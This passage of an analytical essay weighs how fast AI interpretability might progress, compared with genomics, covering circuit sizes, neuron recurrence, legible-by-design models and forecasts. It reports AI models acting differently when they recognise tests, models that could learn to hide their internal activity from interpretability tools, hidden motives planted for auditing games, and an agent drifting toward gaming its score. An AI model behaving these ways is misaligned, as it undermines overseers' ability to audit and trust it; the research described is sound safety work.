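For "circuit only", they fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average value. For "everything else", they fixed the circuit's neurons instead, and for "neither", they fixed all the neurons. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit only, 0.2 for everything else and zero for neither. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

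The circuits came close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total. They were about as small as circuits made from autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the entries of the list that a whole layer adds to *x*, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those entries. Autoencoder circuits also need an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and nobody can interpret that term.

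A circuit like this identifies which neurons a behaviour depends on, but someone still has to work out what each of the 200 does. The task is also very narrow, a choice between two forms of one verb.

Even a low rate of unexplained neurons adds up over a circuit. Suppose that 3% of the neurons in a model are not understood, the middle of Cammarata's range, and that they are spread evenly. The chance that a researcher understands every neuron in a circuit of *n* neurons is then

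0.97^*n*

If 97% of a model's neurons have been explained and the gaps are randomly distributed, the chance that a circuit is fully explained is about 5% for 100 neurons and 0.2% for 200. A typical circuit of 200 would have six unexplained neurons. A researcher might be able to ignore all six if they only support what the other neurons do, but one of them could be the exception that an auditor was looking for.

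The main estimates line up with the four levels of explanation as follows.

| Estimate | What it counts | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | Inner workings of top-tier models | None stated | *Media Monitor*, on Hilton |
| 1.7% | GPT-2 neurons interpretable by the most generous 2023 measure | Trigger | Cammarata |
| About a quarter | Prompts with a satisfying circuit, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dependence | Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 |
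| 73% | Repairable damage undone by simulating a neuron's strong firings | Prediction, one neuron at a time | Tigges and colleagues |
| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job, Qwen3-32B | Mostly trigger and action | Cammarata |
| About 99% or more | Sampled cases in which a neuron didn't add two unrelated concepts | Action | Shone and Dunlap |

Hilton's figure is the hardest to check, because nobody has agreed on a unit for "inner workings". But it is at least about the relevant models, whereas Cammarata, Arora and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all worked on models whose weights are public. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the new methods work on models with unpublished designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that at least some do.

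### Whether larger models are harder to explain

Cammarata found that vision models did not become less legible as they got larger. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller models represented coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, smaller models had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

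Older studies were less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it strongly. None of the newer and larger models they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The same year, OpenAI reported that its automated labels worked poorly on larger language models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

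The 2023 vision result is consistent with the claim that models stay legible as they grow. But it fits poorly with the claim that ordinary design changes make them more legible, since the newer models had many such changes. The results may differ because Cammarata could trace what a neuron connects to, which volunteers who see a few images can't do. Cammarata also modified one design deliberately, while the models in the older study differed in many ways at once.

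Cammarata reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the published measurements of how few neurons a model needs all come from one model with 35 billion weights.

That study extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token so that the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by no more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had reported the same rise. If a model's loss is 2, the increase is 0.058, and the typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls by about 6%.

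Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold:

36 × (21.5 ÷ 37.9) ≈ 20

The last column of the table gives the exponent on model size that would produce each rise. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of neurons needed grows as fast as the model.

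| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Power of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 |

If these trends continued, a model ten times as large would need between 1.7 and 4.5 times as many neurons per token. The trends differ too much between families to support a forecast, and the largest models here are far smaller than today's leading ones.

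These counts are much higher than the 200 neurons in a verb-agreement circuit because they cover everything that goes into predicting the next token, including its topic, style and spelling. They measure how many neurons matter, not how hard each one is to describe. If neurons in larger models are more specific, as Cammarata found for cars, each one may become easier to label while the full explanation of any one output gets longer.

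inneratom-ai also found reasons to treat Goodfire's figure with caution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, or experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left another expert, which is always on, untouched. Counting that expert as well, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it needed 12%.

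The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Neurons in experts seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, a simple clustering method that grouped the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't run this check on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the problem may not arise there. They plan a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

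Some sceptics expect explanations to become useless as models grow, because a faithful explanation of a more complex system has to be more complex too, until nobody can follow it. Potts (2025) describes and rejects this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and is optimistic that researchers can find better kinds of explanation. The rising neuron counts give the sceptics some support, because nobody can use an explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token. The circuits of about 200 neurons support Potts, at least for behaviours that researchers can isolate.

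The amount of behaviour that needs explaining is also growing. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. When it solves a problem this way, an auditor can no longer read the steps and has to find them in the model's internal activity.

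## Whether models resemble genomes in the ways that matter

The fourth premise is that models resemble genomes. Unless it holds, we can't use genomics to judge how long AI models will stay unexplained. Models and genomes differ in many ways, but a difference matters here if it changes how fast researchers can explain a model or how much of it they need to explain.

### Experiments without living cells

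Models are easier to experiment on than cells. Patapoutian's team had to poke 807 living cells to find one ion channel, while a researcher who wants to know what a neuron in a model does can set its output to zero and rerun the model for about a cent. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks are also mostly deterministic, so repeating an experiment gives nearly the same result. Two cells with the same genome don't behave identically, and measuring everything in a cell usually destroys it.

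Some experiments on models have no biological counterpart. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activity at one token into a paragraph of English and then translates the paragraph back into numbers. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a test in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal. Before Claude began the second line, the paragraph gave "rabbit" as the line's likely last word. The researchers edited the paragraph to mention a mouse and a house instead, translated both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity at that one token. The model then used the new words about half the time.

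Developers can also search a model's training data for the causes of its behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the translated paragraphs kept mentioning that the user's first language was probably Russian. Anthropic searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated but the response had not. Biologists have no comparable record of evolution and mostly have to infer a gene's history from living species.

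But access alone hasn't produced understanding. GPT-2's weights had been public for years when Cammarata's 2023 project could explain only 1.7% of its neurons. Anthropic tested its new method in a game where AI agents look for a hidden motive that researchers have trained into a model. Agents with the method won 12–15% of the time, and those without it won less than 3%. When the agents could search the training data, a plain keyword search beat every other tool.

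Access to a model's weights should still make explanation faster, because researchers can test an idea in seconds, while a similar test would take a biologist weeks. But they have to think of the right idea first, and outside auditors get this advantage only if the developer gives them the weights.

### Ten weeks between models

What Patapoutian's team learned about Piezo1 in 2010 is still true, and it will be true of people born in 2050. Knowledge about a particular AI model goes out of date much sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. Their successors came out 69 days later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A one-year project to explain Fable 5.1, started on the day of its release, would have been less than a fifth complete by then.

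How much they lose depends on how much of their work also applies to the next model. Suppose that while a model is current, researchers explain a share *g* of whatever is still unexplained, and that a share *h* of all their explanations hold for its successor. After many releases, the explained share at the end of each model's time settles at

*x* = *g* / (1 − *h*(1 − *g*))

If *g* is 10%, the results are as follows.

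| Share of explanations that carry over (*h*) | Explained share in the long run (*x*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

The human genome is in the last row, so even slow work on it adds up. In the first row, researchers start again with every release and can make progress only by working faster. Short model lifetimes therefore slow the forecast progress, and how much depends mostly on *h*.

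### How far neurons and features recur

Piezo1 is similar in mice and humans because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Two separately trained models have no common ancestor, so if they contain matching neurons, training has produced the same solution twice, much as evolution produced wings in both birds and bats.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such matches in about the most favourable case, five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. The best of thousands of candidates will always look fairly similar, so they subtracted the best match found among random mixtures of neurons:

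excess = average over the other copies of (best real match − best random match)

In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small one. The neurons that recurred usually had clear functions. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to produce a number between 1700 and 2050, which would usually be a year.

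Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from different families, with up to 30 billion weights. They used a looser test, in which two neurons match if each is the other's nearest counterpart. The number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by half to two thirds. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend. If the trend continues, labels borrowed from an unrelated model will cover a smaller fraction of the neurons in each larger model.

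The shared neurons seem to be unusually good at picking out one thing. Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron to identify JavaScript in code from several languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A neuron that also fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a unit that stands more cleanly for one thing is more likely to have a counterpart in another model or brain. It found this across vision models, more weakly across language models, and even between the brains of two macaques.

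Recurrence could therefore help researchers find important parts of a model before anyone knows what they do, just as conservation helps geneticists find important DNA. Switching off the shared neurons sharply reduced the models' performance. But a neuron without a match in other models may still be important, as may DNA found only in primates.

Dravid and colleagues think the unmatched neurons are polysemantic and growing in number, which is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 90%. Their evidence for language models comes from comparing each neuron's output weights directly with the vocabulary, which can be misleading for neurons in early layers. Low recurrence alone doesn't contradict Cammarata, since a neuron can have one clear function that no neuron in another model shares.

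Single entries in the running list *x* that every layer updates also recur only slightly across models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from six families on 627 sentences. They compared how well single entries in one model's list matched entries in another's before and after a random rotation, which mixes the entries but preserves all the distances between sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 before the rotation and 0.25 after it. The difference appeared in every pair they tested, so it is probably real, but it is much too small to justify copying labels from one model's entries to another's.

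Larger structures may recur across models more reliably than smaller ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar overall organisation in small models trained from different random starts, much as two animals might have the same organs built from different proteins.

A more basic problem is that autoencoder features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Stable features carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions, while many unstable ones fired on punctuation or fragments of words.

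That is fairly reassuring, but larger autoencoders learn less consistent features from one run to the next. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. Explaining a large model may take millions of features.

Versions of the same model have much more in common. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared two variants of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained further for mathematics and the other for images. Of the neurons active in either variant on reasoning tasks, 74.5% were active in both, though they may not have done the same thing in each. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier in training. So *h* is probably high when a developer updates a model and low when it trains one from scratch.

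Weak inheritance matters less for models than it would have in genomics. Biologists copied annotations because testing each protein was expensive, whereas a developer can rerun automated labelling on every new model. What doesn't carry over is mainly the work people do by hand, such as explaining a circuit.

### Models built to be easier to read

Developers design a new AI model every few months, and some have tried to make theirs easier to explain, whereas nobody can redesign the human genome for that purpose.

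The easiest changes to adopt are those developers want anyway. For example, ordinary design improvements made Cammarata's image classifier understandable, though the evidence from other vision models is mixed.

Another approach is to force most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In 2025 a team at OpenAI trained small language models this way and found that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to reach the same ability. Even at the low end, a $700 million training run would cost $70 billion, which is more than any developer will pay for a model that is easier to understand.

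Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models trained on text that the company had annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, each model has to rewrite its internal activity *h* as a sum:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is the part made of labelled concepts, *u* is the part made of extra concepts the model learned for itself, and *ε* is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each part added to the score of each possible next token.

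Guide Labs measured how accurately the models detected the labelled concepts, how separate *k* and *u* were, how much of each prediction passed through the concepts, and how well the learned concepts matched their labels. All four improved with more computing. For a model with 8 billion weights, three measures were close to forecasts made from much smaller models, and the fourth was better than forecast.

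These are a developer's own results, and the post doesn't report how much the method reduces capability. The exact accounting also covers only the final step. It can show that the concept "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers computed that the concept applied. An auditor looking for a hidden aim would need to examine those layers and account for anything stored in *u* or *ε*.

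Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from each example. A model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate will get better at mathematics and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each update to the weights into labelled parts and keep only the parts for mathematics. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns the style another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms work for relatively simple behaviours.

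Using interpretability tools in training could make models safer but harder to audit, because a model trained against a tool may learn to look harmless to it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, which would help only if the two sets don't miss the same problems. Goodfire also warns that what a model's parts represent can change during training until the tools no longer fit.

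Developers' control over how models are designed is probably the biggest reason to expect a better outcome than in genomics, but most of the evidence comes from small models. Developers could also adopt designs that are harder to understand. testingthewaters suggests that the recent neuron methods may stop working on the leading labs' models once fully recurrent designs become normal.

### Parts whose effects depend on other parts

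Geneticists call a gene with several effects pleiotropic, like the PAH gene that affects the brain, hair colour and smell. When the effect of one gene depends on another, they call it epistasis. The same measurement works for two neurons, A and B:

interaction = (drop with both off) − (drop with only A off) − (drop with only B off)

If switching off either neuron alone lowers the score of the right answer by 0.1, but switching off both lowers it by 1, the interaction is 0.8. Anyone who tested the neurons only separately would conclude that neither mattered much.

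By 2016, yeast geneticists had made 23 million strains with two altered genes each and had found nearly a million interactions, about one for every 25 strains. If neurons interacted as often, a model with ten million of them would have about two trillion interacting pairs. Nobody knows the real rate for neurons, and testing every pair would take far too much computation.

For both models and genomes, knowing what each part does is only a beginning. Models are easier to understand in one way, because the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found, whereas genes that contribute to the same disease often have no obvious connection. But inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token, while the human genome stays the same size.

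AI agents add a further difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. A gradient can't pass through the random choice of a token, so the methods that trace circuits within one prediction don't extend directly to a whole task. Goodfire says little research has been done on this problem. Understanding of agents could therefore come later than forecast, although experiments on single predictions remain as easy as before.

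### Models that recognise a test

A gene doesn't work differently because someone is studying it. Cells in a dish switch on different genes from cells in a body, but they are responding to conditions such as food and crowding, and would do so even if nobody measured them. Language models, however, can detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. One measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 50%. The four open models scored 78–81%, and the leading commercial models also scored well above 50%.

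A model can recognize a test when asked about it, yet not mention it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%. An auditor who relied on what the model wrote unprompted would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling.

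Anthropic has therefore looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. Using natural language autoencoders, it found such signs on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings for Claude Mythos Preview, gives about 29% for the main set of behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the internal evidence connects the recognition to something the model chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were 32–36%.

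Two other sources give rates for what models write. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | What researchers measured | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Awareness of being tested | 1–2% | *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* |
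| Experimental models | Awareness of being tested | 20.6% | *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions without being asked | 2.3% | *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct detection when asked | 45.5% | *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentions in one alignment evaluation | About 9% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
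| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs, main behavioural tests | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs connected to a choice | 43% | cheema |

The tests and definitions differ, so the table doesn't show a single trend. But recognition is common and isn't limited to one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

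The effect on behaviour is less clear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

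Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made the less expected finding at OpenAI that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. Some models may therefore fail a safety test because they mistake it for a test of something else.

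So recognition can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size for Mythos 5.2. Researchers who trace a circuit on test prompts may also be explaining how the model behaves in tests.

Medical trials have a similar problem. Patients may feel better just because they know they are getting a new drug, so researchers hide who gets it. The nearest equivalent for models is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which builds tests from real past conversations. White-box methods can also help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers made a model behave more as it would in real use by changing its internal activity. Genomics never needed these precautions, which add to the work of every audit.

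### How complete a safety claim has to be

The genome is still largely unexplained, but medicine has developed effective treatments without first understanding all of its roughly 20,000 genes. Doctors began treating the disease caused by broken PAH genes in the 1950s, with a diet low in phenylalanine, decades before anyone had sequenced the gene. In the mid-2000s, geneticists found that people with a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease. Drug companies developed antibodies that block the gene's protein, and regulators approved the first in 2015.

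Some safety work requires only a partial understanding of the model. Goodfire argues that developers can make meaningful progress without complete understanding, because broad traits such as caution are fairly easy to detect and shape. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave one dangerous answer also needs to understand only the parts of the model that produced that answer.

A claim that a model has no hidden aims is harder to support, because it is about every part of the model. Suppose auditors understand a random tenth of the neurons, and a dangerous behaviour depends on 20 neurons. The chance that they understand at least one of the 20 is

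1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

That might be enough to raise an alarm if the one neuron looks suspicious. But if the tenth they understand looks harmless, the auditors still can't conclude that the model is safe. The calculation is also optimistic, since researchers tend to explain common functions first, and a dangerous behaviour may depend on rare ones.

A safety claim doesn't strictly require a complete explanation. It could rest on a search with a known chance of success. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit finds such aims 15% of the time, about as often as agents with Anthropic's new method won its auditing game when they couldn't search the training data. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls only from 10% to

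(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

At a 90% success rate, it would fall to about 1%. Auditors would have to measure that rate on models with planted aims, then assume that real aims are no harder to find.

Medicine also has clinical trials, so a company can sell a drug without fully understanding how it works if enough patients have taken it safely. Behavioural tests do the same job for AI models, but they are less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. When auditors can't trust the behaviour they see, they have to learn more from the model's internals. For the strongest safety claims, they will need a more complete explanation than medicine needed.

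### Which way the differences point

The fourth premise holds only in part. Researchers may well explain models faster than biologists explained genomes, because experiments on models are much easier and developers can change a model's design. They could still understand too little to support the strongest safety claims, because models keep changing, can recognise tests, and have to be safe in situations nobody has tried.

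| Point | How models compare with genomes | Effect on the forecast | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers with the weights can run almost any experiment in software | Faster | Strong for single parts, weaker for whole behaviours |
| Stability | New versions can arrive within ten weeks | Slower | Strong on release dates, weaker on how much knowledge is lost |
| Inheritance | Few neurons closely match those in separately trained models, but updated versions share many | Slower, mainly for explanations worked out by hand | Moderate, and mostly from small or older models |
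| Design | Developers can build models to be more legible | Faster, if the cost is acceptable | Weak for the largest models |
| Context | Both have parts with several effects and parts that interact | Little change, perhaps slower for agents | Moderate |
| Response to study | Models can recognise tests | Slower, because audits need extra checks | Strong that it happens, mixed on how it changes behaviour |
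| Purpose | Ruling out a danger takes more knowledge than finding one treatment | More to explain before the work is useful for the strongest claims | An argument, with little direct measurement |

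## Forecasts of when understanding could catch up

Researchers can explain more parts of a system every year and still fall further behind. Suppose the number of parts grows at a rate *n* per year and the number of explained parts at a rate *k*. The explained share then changes at the rate *k* − *n*, and after *t* years it is

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × *e*^((*k* − *n*)*t*)

where *s*₀ is the share today. If *k* is larger than *n*, the time needed to reach a target share *S* is ln(*S*/*s*₀) / (*k* − *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* is smaller, that time never comes.

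### UniProt's record

UniProt's first release, in December 2003, had about 140,000 reviewed entries out of 1.15 million, or 12%. By mid-2024 it had about 572,000 out of 246 million, or 0.23%. The average rates over those 20.5 years were

*n* = ln(246 ÷ 1.15) / 20.5 ≈ 0.26

*k* = ln(572 ÷ 140) / 20.5 ≈ 0.07

Curators quadrupled the number of reviewed entries, and the reviewed share still halved every 3.6 years or so.

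*k* changed sharply around 2010, which the averages don't show. Curators had reviewed about 520,000 entries by late 2010, and the total has grown by less than 1% a year since. Extending the 2003–2010 trend would have given a forecast of about 7 million reviewed entries by 2024, about twelve times the actual number. Growth rates for explained parts are a poor basis for long forecasts, because they depend on how many people do the work and which parts they choose.

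A second version of the model separates labels from checked labels. Software can label proteins as fast as laboratories sequence them, so the labelled share can stay close to 100% while the checked share falls. If *c* is the checked share, *l* the labelled share and *w* the fraction of unchecked labels that are wrong, the share of proteins with a correct label is

*c* + (*l* − *c*)(1 − *w*)

With *l* at 100%, *c* at 0.1% and *w* at 20%, about 80% of proteins have a correct label, but users know whether the label is correct for only 0.1% of proteins.

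The checked share would take a very long time to catch up. In 2022 about 0.11% of the proteins in UniProt's reference organisms had a function supported by experiment, and experimental annotations in the Gene Ontology have since grown by about 5% a year. If tested proteins grew at that rate and nobody ever sequenced another protein, half would have experimental support after

ln(0.5 ÷ 0.0011) / 0.05 ≈ 122 years

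### The same model for neurons

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year gives a rough value of *n* for AI models. Suppose developers split the extra computing evenly between larger models and more training text, so that the number of weights grows by √5, or 2.24-fold, a year. Neurons multiply more slowly than weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many weights as the smallest but only 14.6 times as many neurons, which makes the number of neurons proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.68. Neurons would then grow by

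2.24^0.68 ≈ 1.73

or 73% a year, which corresponds to an *n* of 0.55.

Automated labeling can easily keep up, since a developer can relabel a whole model for a few percent of its training cost. Human checking is slower. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. If 150 specialists each spent 1,800 hours a year checking neurons, at half an hour per neuron, they would check 540,000 a year. If a model had ten million neurons and stayed current for ten weeks, they would check about 100,000 of them in that time, or 1%.

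The table starts from that 1% and assumes that specialists begin again with each new model, which is pessimistic.

| Who does the checking | Time until half the neurons are checked, if models keep growing | The same, if models stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, whose number doubles every two years | Never, because the share falls | 11 years |
| Specialists with AI tools, whose output doubles every year | 27 years | 6 years |
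| AI agents whose checks are as reliable as a specialist's | As soon as a developer pays for it | As soon as a developer pays for it |

The last row has no waiting time because the work is already affordable. Even Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost at most $17 million to run on ten million neurons. But the agent drifted towards gaming its score, so its checks are not yet as trustworthy as this row assumes.

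The forecast shifts by years or decades with the assumed growth rates, but it can go from "never" to "now" depending on who can do a trustworthy check. These forecasts cover only the easier part of the problem, because checking every neuron would still leave open how the neurons work together.

### Dates and doubts

The best-known dates come from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

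The optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits. It had also run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. He also worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the MRI was ready.

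In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a much more modest target. It aimed by 1 October to use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). It had moderate confidence in this part of the goal, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before release. It retired the goal on 19 October, reporting that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), updated that day, has no dated goal for interpretability.

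Evidence in every system card is real progress, but it is far from reliably detecting most problems. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents using its new translation method won at most 15% of the time without access to the training data. Anthropic has almost certainly missed its goal if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, and would need a very large improvement in about a year if it meant the end. The bet on 2030–2035 is still open.

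Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that current lines of research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people. Nanda gives several reasons:

- The tools have errors and miss things.
- Nobody has a correct answer to measure progress against.
- Alongside their clean structure, models seem to have a long tail of messy special cases.
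- Failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't prove that there isn't one.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools can't read it.

Nanda raised these doubts in 2025, when superposition was one of the main examples of what the tools could miss. The later neuron measurements weaken that example but have little effect on the others.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Nanda suggests, loosely, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A method that found 90% of problems would comfortably meet Anthropic's 2027 goal, yet it would miss 100 times as many as Nanda's standard allows. Nanda also thinks interpretability is worth having as one layer among several. For example, if behavioural tests miss 20% of problems, a white-box audit misses 50%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss 10%.

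Potts made a more practical complaint in August 2025, that interpretability had produced no clear safety success. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits to do either. If responsible for judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

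In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about the broader question of alignment. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. This is a doubt about how much automation will help, not a forecast about interpretability, since an alignment method might work without a full explanation of the model.

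### When AI does the research

Biologists did nearly all the work in genomics, with growing help from software. If AI systems can do interpretability research themselves, the pace of genomics may be a poor guide to how long that research will take. This is the strongest reason to expect interpretability to follow a different timeline.

Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than researchers feared, partly because they can study a network's neurons directly. This allows what Cammarata calls "rapid normal science", in which AI agents test explanations by running experiments on a very large scale. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, makes a similar case, noting that language models can already do much of the tedious sorting and labelling of a model's parts, and that other areas of AI advanced quickly once people scaled them up. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true, but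 it says the timeline is uncertain and success isn't guaranteed.

The best evidence for automation comes from a study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

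This is a strong result for problems that have a score, where an agent can try many methods, measure each one and keep the best. But an agent can reduce a failure without explaining it, and researchers have no score they can trust for explanations.

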